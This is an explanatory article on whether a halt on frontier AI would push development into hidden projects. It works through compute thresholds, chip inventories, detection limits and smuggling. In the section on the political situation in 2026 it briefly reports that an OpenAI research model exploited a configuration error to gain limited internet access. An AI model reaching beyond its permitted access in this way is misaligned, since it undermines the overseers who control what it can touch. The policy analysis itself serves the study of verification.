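# Covert AI development under a pause or prohibition

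## The claim that a halt would push AI development into secrecy

A halt is a binding stop on frontier AI development, which is work towards systems more capable than the best of the day. A halt is called a pause if it has a planned end and a prohibition if it doesn't. Covert AI development is work on advanced AI that violates a halt and that its developers hide from the monitors. No such halt exists, but several groups have drafted one, mostly because they fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far outperforms humans at every mental task.

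A common objection to these drafts is that states, armed forces or criminal groups would continue AI development in secret, with less oversight, and leave the world worse off than it would be without a halt.

### Who raises the objection

The objection has several versions, which differ over who would develop AI in secret. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation whose Technical Governance Team wrote one of the drafts, gives a version about China: "They would say one thing and then turn around and start a covert project". This is MIRI's paraphrase of its critics, who might put it less bluntly themselves.

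A reader replying to MIRI on the forum LessWrong asked how anyone would "prevent one of the Latin American drug cartels from doing a successful ASI project". The reader argued that cartels have money and an interest in unusual weapons, that a halt would leave idle chips for them to acquire, and that a surprising number of AI researchers would defect to them.

When the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, announced a rival plan, one commenter worried about what would happen if someone discovered a very efficient way to make superintelligence and the US and Chinese governments both knew of it. Each could then "secretly defect on the deal" without the other noticing.

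Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), who wrote the MIRI draft, share some of this worry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* singles out two threats to the agreement it proposes: countries that stay outside it, and covert state-backed projects in countries that have joined. It concedes that world leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a hidden project against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

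Countries outside the agreement pose a different problem because they have no need to hide their AI development. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Export controls and diplomatic pressure can help with countries outside the agreement, but better detection of hidden projects does little.

### Five claims in a chain

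The objection holds only if all of the following are true:

1. A motive to cheat survives the halt.
2. Some actor has the means: chips, power, money and people with the know-how.
3. The project stays hidden long enough to matter.
4. Secret work is more dangerous than open work.
5. The result is worse than having no halt.

The easiest part of the claim to accept is the motive, and it is sensible to assume that somebody will want to cheat. The LessWrong reader thought that a halt would strengthen the motive, since whoever built ASI while everyone else stood still would gain a decisive advantage. MIRI answers that leaders who believed ASI would kill everybody would go to extreme lengths to stop anyone from building it. But a government can sign for other reasons. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China joins partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie, and a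 government that signs for that reason still has a reason to cheat. The commenter who worried about both superpowers similarly argued that a leader would have to fear ASI far more to forgo it when a rival could be running it in secret than to support a deal in the first place.

It is more doubtful that cartels could get the chips and researchers they would need. MIRI told the reader that its agreement would let chip owners keep running existing AI models on monitored hardware, so cartels would have to compete with legal buyers for chips. It also expects a hard crackdown on smuggling. It thinks social pressure, and the kind of work governments already do to counter terrorist recruitment, would keep most of the small pool of qualified researchers away from the cartels. It still called the problem non-trivial and the cartels an interesting case.

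The third claim is about whether inspectors would discover a covert project before it finished. Detection lag, the time between a project's start and its discovery, matters only relative to the time the project needs. A lag of two years is short enough if the project needs ten years, but too long if it needs one.

Multiplying the probabilities of these three claims, each conditional on the ones before it, gives the chance that a single suspect's dangerous project goes undiscovered. For example, if each probability were 50%, that chance would be one in eight. The chance that at least one suspect succeeds rises with the number of suspects.

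The last two claims are about harm, and one can be true without the other. A hidden team may well take more risks than an open one because no outsiders check its work, yet have so few chips that the world is still safer than it would have been with a dozen open projects running at full speed. Evidence that secrecy is bad for safety is therefore not enough to show that the halt was a mistake.

### The usual reply, and what frontier AI takes to build

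Defenders of a halt usually reply that frontier AI needs data centers and power supplies too large to hide. This reply depends on how developers train a model. Chips process huge amounts of data and adjust the model's weights, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers that determine its behavior. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who copies it can run the model, which is called inference, without repeating the training. Scher and colleagues therefore want a halt before anyone trains a dangerous system. After that, controls would also have to cover inference.

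Compute is the processing capacity used for either task. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and analysts measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100 chip, which performs about 990 trillion FLOP per second.

A hidden project with 100,000 H100-equivalents serves as a running example here. If its chips ran at half their rated speed, the utilization that Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate the cost of training runs, the project would perform 10^24 FLOP in under six hours, 10^25 in a little over two days and 10^27 in just under eight months. A cluster of 16 H100s at the same utilization would need about two weeks for 10^22 FLOP and four years for 10^24. For comparison, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

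Frontier AI work takes thousands of specialized chips, which are expensive and come from very few suppliers. According to MIRI, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that such chips require. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, estimated that about 99 percent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centers that their owners could declare.

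All this counts against the second and third claims but does not address the motive for secrecy. It is also weaker for small projects than for large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents "cannot be ruled out", and the MIRI post offers a guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring. The running example falls within both ranges.

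The reply also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method, has cut the compute needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. If that continued, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 11,000 in two years and 1,200 in four.

Verification establishes whether the parties to a halt keep the rules, and enforcement is what the other parties do when one breaks them. MIRI relies heavily on enforcement. It expects frightened governments to spend billions on better inspections, to demand more intrusive ones where milder ones leave doubt, and, as a last resort, to destroy the data centers of a state that will not prove its compliance. The author calls this "verification at gunpoint". The threat deters only a government that expects to be caught, so enforcement cannot make up for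 verification that fails to detect violations.

### Two proposals and their thresholds

The MIRI draft is the stricter of the two plans that most of this discussion draws on. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China and open to all states. The coalition would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Coalition governments would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and give inspectors continuing physical access to them. People could still use today's models. The draft also restricts research that would advance AI towards ASI or undermine verification, because better algorithms would otherwise make the compute limits less and less effective. Scher and colleagues think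 the halt might have to last for decades.

"AI 2040: Plan A", a year-by-year scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would let AI development continue under monitoring. The group calls it a ["recommendation, not a prediction"](#).

Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed some of the plan's writing, describes its terms in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing chips, and move them into data centers that each side may audit. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. It assumes that a cheating government would hide the other 1.5 percent, and calculates that reaching a runaway acceleration of AI research with them would take more than a decade. Meanwhile, both countries would raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same rate,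 stop in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts, and reach superintelligence in 2040. Developers would publish their research methods, and if the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centers built under it. In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, the authors estimate a 5 to 20 percent chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it.

Plan A is a halt only in a loose sense, since it forbids runaway acceleration but allows slower progress. Kokotajlo argues that a covert team using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the legal projects. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the most advanced legal AI would stop improving, so even a slow covert project would eventually surpass it.

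Other drafts set much higher limits than MIRI's. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that four give numerical compute thresholds, the amounts of computing above which an agreement forbids, licenses or monitors AI work. The four are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). Some drafts also cap the speed of a cluster, which the table converts into H100-equivalents at 990 trillion FLOP per second each.

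| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Training licensed or monitored above | Cluster forbidden above | Cluster licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | no figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | no figure | no figure | no figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (about 10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (about 100 H100s) |
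| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (about 100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (about 1,000 H100s) |

The limits in the strictest and loosest bans on training differ by a factor of a thousand. The running example of 100,000 H100-equivalents is at Aguirre's ceiling for a single cluster, ten times Miotti's, and more than 6,000 times the size at which MIRI would require monitoring. A low threshold leaves a wider margin of safety, but it also turns very small clusters into violations. Seventeen unmonitored H100s would break the MIRI rules and be close to impossible to find, yet they would need almost four years to reach even 10^24 FLOP. The number of violations is therefore a poor measure of danger, and an assessor has to determine how large a violation must be to be dangerous.

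### The political situation at the end of 2026

No government is close to adopting any of these drafts. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) described industry and government calls for a pause at the time. The House version would stop work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and safety rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026). The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare that with existing penalties for unlawful work on nuclear weapons in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence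 Act*.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Both versions went to committee and neither became law. Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. A domestic law would not restrict foreign projects, though the sponsors would make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries.

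President Trump opposes limits of this kind. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quoted him in November rejecting "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that month that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, though no written statement recorded the agreement. Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments had agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a meeting due by November. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the dialogue has no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain development in either country.

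The closest thing to a halt so far was voluntary and brief. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company disclosed the restart three weeks later, on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI broke no rule, since a voluntary pause carries no duty to report its end, but the episode gives some idea of how little outsiders can see without inspectors.

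### The order of the assessment

To test the objection against a particular halt, an analyst first decides how large a covert project would have to be to be worth looking for, because every later estimate depends on that size. The analyst then estimates how many chips could escape registration and whether they would be enough for such a project. After that, the analyst considers whether the shape, heat or power use of a building full of those chips would reveal it, and whether its operators could avoid detection by spreading the chips over many small sites.

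The analyst then estimates what a hidden team could build and who among its members might talk. Governments and criminal groups need separate treatment because a state controls territory and can order silence, while a cartel must also hide from the state. From these estimates, the analyst can calculate the chance of detection in time and compare a partly evaded halt with no halt.

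## Setting the size of the project to look for

The number of chips that makes a hidden project dangerous depends on what its developers want to build and what they already have when they start. If the purpose of a halt is to prevent ASI, the projects that matter most are those that could produce AI more capable than the best model that exists when the halt begins. Nobody knows how much compute that would take, but an assessor can calculate how much compute a given number of chips would provide in a given time and compare it with what the leading companies have used so far.

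Those companies use compute to train new models from scratch in one large run, to run many smaller experiments to find out what works, to train existing models further, and to run finished models, some of which now do part of the research. A covert project may need all four uses or only the last two.

### One large training run

The largest training run with a published estimate produced Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, puts it at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. To see whether the running example could repeat that run, an assessor needs to know how much of their rated speed the chips would reach. They never reach all of it, partly because they wait for data and for one another. At 40 percent utilization, the arithmetic is:

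100,000 chips × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second

5 × 10^26 FLOP ÷ 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second ≈ 12.6 million seconds, or about 146 days

The length of the run depends heavily on utilization. At the 50 percent that Scher and colleagues assume, it would take 117 days. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15 to 35 percent for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At 25 percent, the run would take 234 days. As a cross-check, Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which 100,000 chips would supply in 103 days. This implies a utilization of 57 percent, which is high, but Epoch AI warns that its figure relies on public statements from xAI that are often vague. A fair range is three to eight months.

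Grok 4 is more than a year old, and larger runs have probably happened since. It was still the largest on Epoch AI's list in September 2026, but the list includes only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, the largest run of mid-2026 took about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take the running example two years. An unofficial estimate on LessWrong puts the largest models of 2026 lower, at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take a little over a year. So 146 days is the time needed to match the published frontier of 2025, and matching the current one would take longer.

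Longer training can also make up for having fewer chips. The Grok 4 run would take 292 days with 50,000 chips and four years with 10,000. Companies have good reason to avoid such long runs, because a rival that starts later with better methods and more chips can finish first. Epoch AI based its estimate of the longest sensible run on trends in algorithmic progress, hardware prices and training budgets. A halt would slow all of these, and a covert team with no competitor could sensibly accept a run of a year or more. Small clusters would therefore be more useful under a halt than they are today.

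### Starting from weights that already exist

A project can skip the large run if it steals a frontier model's weights or downloads published ones.

Downloading published weights saves small projects far more training time than large ones. A cluster of 16 H100s would need about 20 years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, whose weights DeepSeek published. The running example, a project with 100,000 chips, could do it in 28 hours, so the download saves it almost nothing. It would gain far more from stealing an unpublished frontier model.

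Copied weights also weaken any rule that applies only to training runs. When Epoch AI records the training compute of a model built on another, it includes the base model's training compute. An inspector who measured the activity of hidden chips would see only the additional training.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US agencies agree on security guidelines to protect weights from theft. It also wants them to help companies counter distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer gains less from distillation than from stealing the weights, but doesn't have to break into anything. It is still unclear whether good security can prevent weight theft. The AI Futures Project listed this question for further research for *Plan A*, and said that developers in its scenario would have to stay paused until they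 were confident of the answer.

A covert team with copied weights would probably want to improve them. One common method is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for reaching goals. It used to take a small share of training compute, but the share is rising. Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI said it spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Suppose further training took a tenth of the FLOP of the Grok 4 run. In the running example, this would take 15 days at 40 percent utilization. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, though, and Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 percent utilization. At 10 percent, the training would take 58 days.

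Further training can matter more than the size of the run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, although GPT-4.5 was an earlier and weaker model. OpenAI probably used more compute in total to develop GPT-5, because its spending on compute for research and development (R&D) rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

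### Experiments and AI researchers

Most research compute goes to work that outsiders never see. Denain and Wu found that the final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6 percent of spending on R&D compute at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 percent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

Leaving out experiments is the most serious error in sizing only the training run. If the running example divided its time in the same proportions, a model on the scale of Grok 4 would take 1.8 to 4.2 years, not 146 days. However, the shares measure spending, and experiments get fewer FLOP per dollar because chips sit idle between them. A project that copies known methods might also need fewer experiments than a company exploring new ones. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, as does Anthropic's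 claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models. Z.ai's share does not fit it, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

Having no customers gives a covert project one advantage over a company, since it can use all its compute for R&D. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, and that it divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference for its users. The running example has about as much compute as OpenAI had nine months after it released GPT-4. It has 6 percent of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025, but if it served no users it would have about a ninth of OpenAI's research compute.

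Some of the project's compute would go to AI systems that do research, which could make up for a small staff. How much compute they would need is hard to say. IFP finds good evidence that companies are automating more of their research, but only limited evidence that this has sped up AI progress so far. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast*, from an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, defined a "superhuman coder" partly by how much compute it uses. With 5 percent of its compute, a company could run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. At OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, that 5 percent would be 87,000 H100-equivalents, or most of the running example. A covert project running one copy for each OpenAI researcher would need only about 2,900. The compute needed for inference therefore depends on how large an AI research force the project wants, though these figures follow from a definition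 and nobody has measured them.

### How compute limits the pace of research

A team with fewer chips finds better methods more slowly, because it can run fewer experiments. It also gains less from each method, because its training runs are smaller. In the same list of research for *Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that with a tenth of the research compute, these effects together would make an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about 6 times slower. Its 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8 times.

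The group derived this from a small mathematical model. It measures capability by all the training compute a project has used, with each FLOP weighted by how efficient the project's methods were at the time. Losing chips therefore doesn't take away an AI model the project already has, and discovering a better method doesn't improve training that is already finished. Research effort makes the methods more efficient, but each gain makes the next one harder.

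Right after a tenfold cut, capability grows ten times more slowly. Methods keep improving, though, and their rate of improvement falls by less than a factor of ten. The smaller project therefore reaches each level of capability later, but with better methods than the larger project had at that level, which recovers some of the lost speed. Once this has settled down, the slowdown is:

slowdown = 10^((a + b) / (1 + b))

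Here *a* is how strongly research effort depends on compute for experiments. If *a* is 1, a tenth of the compute gives a tenth of the effort, and if *a* is 0, the effort does not change. *b* is how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If they barely get harder, the slowdown equals the factor by which research effort falls. If they quickly get much harder, the slowdown approaches the full factor of ten. Purely as an illustration, *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1.25 give a slowdown of 6.

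The published estimate comes from simulations over a range of such values. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast methods are improving today. How much that improvement depends on experiment compute also matters, and the group estimated this by polling AI researchers, which is better than guessing but isn't a measurement. If the cut comes two years before AI can fully take over coding, the median falls to about 5. The model also treats all training as one continuous run, so the smaller project never has to restart from scratch. This favors the smaller project, so the true slowdown may be larger.

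The factor of 6 compares two projects that each have a fixed amount of compute, so the covert project is 6 times slower than a large laboratory that has stopped buying chips. Today's laboratories keep buying chips, and stopping would itself slow them down a lot. In one run of the group's larger forecasting model, with Kokotajlo's parameters, freezing compute at the start of 2027 delayed the automation of coding from 2030 to 2039.

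*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a similar view by a different method. An AI system's "time horizon" is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. In the paper's model, algorithmic progress depends on growth in compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. The evidence comes from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which time horizons rose with training compute in much the same way. Under OpenAI's projection of its compute, AI systems would manage month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. The paper acknowledges that its experimental support is limited. That support also does not cover a project whose stock of chips stays fixed for years.

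The covert project in the running example has about a ninth of the research compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, so the estimate for a tenfold cut applies almost directly. Work that would take OpenAI two years with its end-of-2025 compute would take the covert project about 12 years, with a range of 7 to 16. If a halt began later, the project would start with better methods but be further behind in chips, since OpenAI planned to roughly triple its compute spending in 2026.

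### The evidence that good ideas need few chips

Some people dispute that research depends so heavily on compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the need for large experiments as one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own improvement without more chips. If small experiments are enough, that objection fails, and limiting hardware gives much less assurance that a halt will hold.

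MIRI reported that about two thirds of recent algorithmic innovations used less computing capacity than 16 H100s, and about two thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP. These are the two monitoring limits in MIRI's own draft. It concluded that its chip controls alone would block only about a third of innovations.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations in pretraining (the large run that first produces a model) that were used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or their predecessors. For each innovation, Barnett, who works at MIRI, added up the compute used for experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware where he could. The Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no FLOP because they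 were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some of these still needed many chips to test. A cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

Barnett acknowledges that this method misses failed experiments, the earlier work that each paper built on, and many of the later, larger tests that showed whether an idea still worked at scale. It also leaves out unpublished work by closed companies such as OpenAI and all methods for further training. These gaps mostly make innovation appear to have needed less compute than it did. However, researchers with few chips would use them more sparingly and might look for ideas that need less compute.

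The requirements are also rising. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the speed of the hardware across the sample grew by a factor of about 2.1 a year. If both trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. That is well beyond a 16-chip laboratory but within reach of the running example.

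Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that companies often find improvements equivalent to having about 1.2 times as much compute, sometimes 2 times and very occasionally 10 times. A tenfold gain equals twelve or thirteen of the small ones multiplied together. If the large gains appear only in large experiments, a team with few chips could miss most of the progress even if it found most of the innovations.

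Barnett's findings are compatible with a sixfold slowdown because they concern the size of each experiment, whereas the slowdown depends largely on how many experiments a team can run. A laboratory with 16 chips can run one 16-chip experiment at a time, while the running example has enough chips for 6,250. The project could easily test most individual ideas, but it would be short of chips for testing thousands of them and then confirming the best at full scale.

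The MIRI draft is meant to make that last step harder by allowing only approved techniques in training above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips. A covert team would then have to run its large tests on its own hidden chips. But the team could still read other researchers' published work, and small laboratories might unknowingly do much of its exploratory work.

### How a fixed threshold loses its force

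Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3 a year for algorithmic progress, while *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates about 3.5. A halt that restricted research would presumably slow this progress, but by an unknown amount. MIRI's gut estimate is that algorithmic progress would fall to perhaps a third of its present rate if the 500 most important researchers stopped working on frontier AI.

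The table starts from a capability that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. It gives the compute needed for the same capability after five years, the number of H100s that could supply that compute in 146 days at 40 percent utilization, and when the training run would fall below two of the thresholds in the drafts.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after five years | H100s needed for a 146-day run | Time until below 10^25 FLOP | Time until below 10^24 FLOP |
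|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 times | 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 190 | 3.1 years | 5.0 years |
| 3 times | 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 410 | 3.6 years | 5.7 years |
| 1.7 times (half as fast) | 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 6,400 | 7.1 years | 11.3 years |
| 1.4 times (a third as fast) | 8.0 × 10^25 FLOP | 16,000 | 10.7 years | 17.0 years |

At today's pace, the compute needed for the capability would fall below Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit of 10^25 in under four years, and after five it would be nearly down to MIRI's limit of 10^24. Under the looser drafts by Miotti and colleagues and by Aguirre, a run of this size would need a license but would be below the threshold for a ban from the first day.

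The top two rows are probably too pessimistic for a strict halt. Researchers measured those rates while the industry was multiplying its compute every year, and progress would slow without that growth if it depends on compute. But even in the bottom row, the number of chips falls by a factor of six in five years. A halt meant to last decades needs either a threshold that comes down over time or effective limits on research.

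### Choosing a size for a particular halt

An assessor should choose at least two sizes, because the right one depends heavily on whether the weights of the best models are secure when the halt begins. If they are, 100,000 H100-equivalents is a reasonable size to look for. Such a project could train a model like Grok 4 in months, but the research to go beyond it would take years. With 10,000 chips, the training alone would take four years.

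If a suspect already has frontier weights, 10,000 chips is a better size to look for. On the same illustrative figures for further training, a project that size could improve its copied model in 5 to 19 months. An inspector who ruled out every site large enough for a frontier training run would still miss it.

Both sizes have to come down as methods improve, including methods the suspect didn't invent. A covert project with only a few percent of a leading company's chips is still a concern, because a long halt gives even a slow project time to catch up.

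## Counting the chips that could escape registration

A covert project needs chips that the monitors don't know about. An analyst can set an upper limit on their number by subtracting the chips that inspectors can trace and find from all the AI chips ever made. The remainder will also include broken chips, chips with small and harmless owners, and counting errors, so it is hard to decide how much of it to worry about.

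### From chips made to chips unaccounted for

Koopmanschap and Barten did this subtraction with data Epoch AI gathered from public sources. Manufacturers had made about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and Epoch AI could name the company that owned 15.7 million of them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

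Locating the chips is harder than identifying their owners. Epoch AI had identified facilities that hold only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large facilities.

| Stage of the count | Chips | Share of all chips made |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 20.2 million | 100% |
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Not traced to a company | 4.5 million | 22% |
| Untraced, attributed to China | 1.12 million | 6% |
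| Untraced, other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| In a facility that Epoch AI has identified | about 3 million | 15% |
| Still unaccounted for after further tracing (rough estimate) | about 1 million | 5% |

Koopmanschap and Barten refer to "chips", but they are probably counting H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, implies a world total of about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to their figure of 20.2 million. The usual conversion, set out in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, so an older Nvidia A100 counts as about a third of an H100. In one smuggling case, about 80,000 chips count as 141,000 H100-equivalents because half were newer, faster B200s.

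The inventory leaves out phones, ordinary computers and gaming cards. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Nobody could use that many in secret. MIRI thinks a covert team might buy up gaming cards and modify them for AI, but that inspectors would very likely notice.

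### Why an untraced chip is not yet a hidden chip

Most chips without a known owner have probably gone untraced because nobody has had a reason to look them up. A government could demand sales records from Nvidia and its distributors, which Epoch AI, as an outside group, could not. Most owners would also register their chips once the law required it, since an unregistered chip would be illegal to run and hard to sell. A university with 500 chips, for example, may well be untraced today but would have little reason to avoid registering.

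For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further tracing would reduce the 4.5 million to on the order of a million. They treat this figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster but give no calculation for it. A single cluster would reach that size only if one owner held nearly all the missing chips.

If China joined a halt, its government would declare most of the 1.12 million chips attributed to the country. The other parties would still have to count the chips themselves, because the declaration would come from the state they most suspect.

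A count by owner can also understate the number of missing chips, because a company can own chips on paper that are no longer in its buildings. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023. Nvidia had catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips at the company's sites. An inventory by owner could list all 136,000 as traced, although about 50,000 appear to be missing. Nobody has proved that those chips went to China, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none did.

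Even a physical count of every declared chip would leave some doubt. The covert project in the running example uses 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is 0.5 percent of 20.2 million. Unless the records of production, breakage and scrapping are accurate to better than 0.5 percent, honest errors in them could be as large as the whole project. With ten times as many chips in the world, the records would have to be accurate to 0.05 percent.

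### How many chips would escape

Both groups whose plans are discussed here have estimated how many chips monitors would miss. MIRI guesses 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents, counting both chips hidden before the agreement and chips never meant for AI.

The AI Futures Project estimated for *Plan A*, with 80 percent confidence, that China could hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute at the start of the deal without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China competently diverts chips starting a year before the deal, and that the United States competently carries out its side of the plan.

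"Unambiguous evidence" is a demanding standard, and the United States might strongly suspect that a stockpile existed without being able to prove it. The estimate covers only China, so any chips that other governments hid would add to the total.

A year's head start would make a large difference because the world's stock of chips is growing so fast. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. To reach that from 22 million at the end of 2025, the stock would have to slightly more than double each year, so about half of all chips would be less than a year old when the deal began. China could divert those chips at the point of sale, which is easier than removing them from a working data center. Similarly, governments that began recording chip sales a year or two before a halt would have records of most of the world's compute when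 it started.

Growth also changes what a percentage means. The table applies the AI Futures Project's range to both the present stock and the projected one.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents outside monitoring | Share of world stock | Projects of 100,000 this could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, upper bound | about 1 million | 5% | 10 |
| MIRI | 10,000 to 500,000 | 0.05% to 2.5% | 0.1 to 5 |
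| *Plan A*, stock of 20.2 million | 20,000 to 280,000 | 0.1% to 1.4% | 0.2 to 2.8 |
| *Plan A*, stock of 200 million | 200,000 to 2.8 million | 0.1% to 1.4% | 2 to 28 |

If a halt began with today's stock of chips, the running example would be near the middle of the AI Futures Project's range. If it began in 2029, the example would be below that range. Hidden projects would therefore be larger under a later halt, even if monitors accounted for the same percentage of chips.

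The group's figures for the size of a covert project differ widely. Its median estimate was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that the United States finds the project, but one branch of the scenario gives the project about 500,000. The 1.5 percent of chips that *Introducing Plan A* leaves untraced would come to 3 million. The group says its members had different intuitions about covert projects, and it thinks further work could improve the analysis a lot.

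### What chip smuggling to China suggests

The closest real test of these estimates is the smuggling of AI chips into China, which has gone on despite American export controls.

The United States restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Between those dates, Chinese companies could still legally buy Nvidia's A800 and H800, so they had less need to smuggle. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in that period exceeded $9 billion, according to congressional testimony by the policy analyst Gregory Allen, who found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. After the United States also restricted the H20, another chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025, smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in about three months, the Financial Times reported. Smuggling seems to grow when legal supply shrinks, and a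 halt would reduce legal supply much further.

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of China's.

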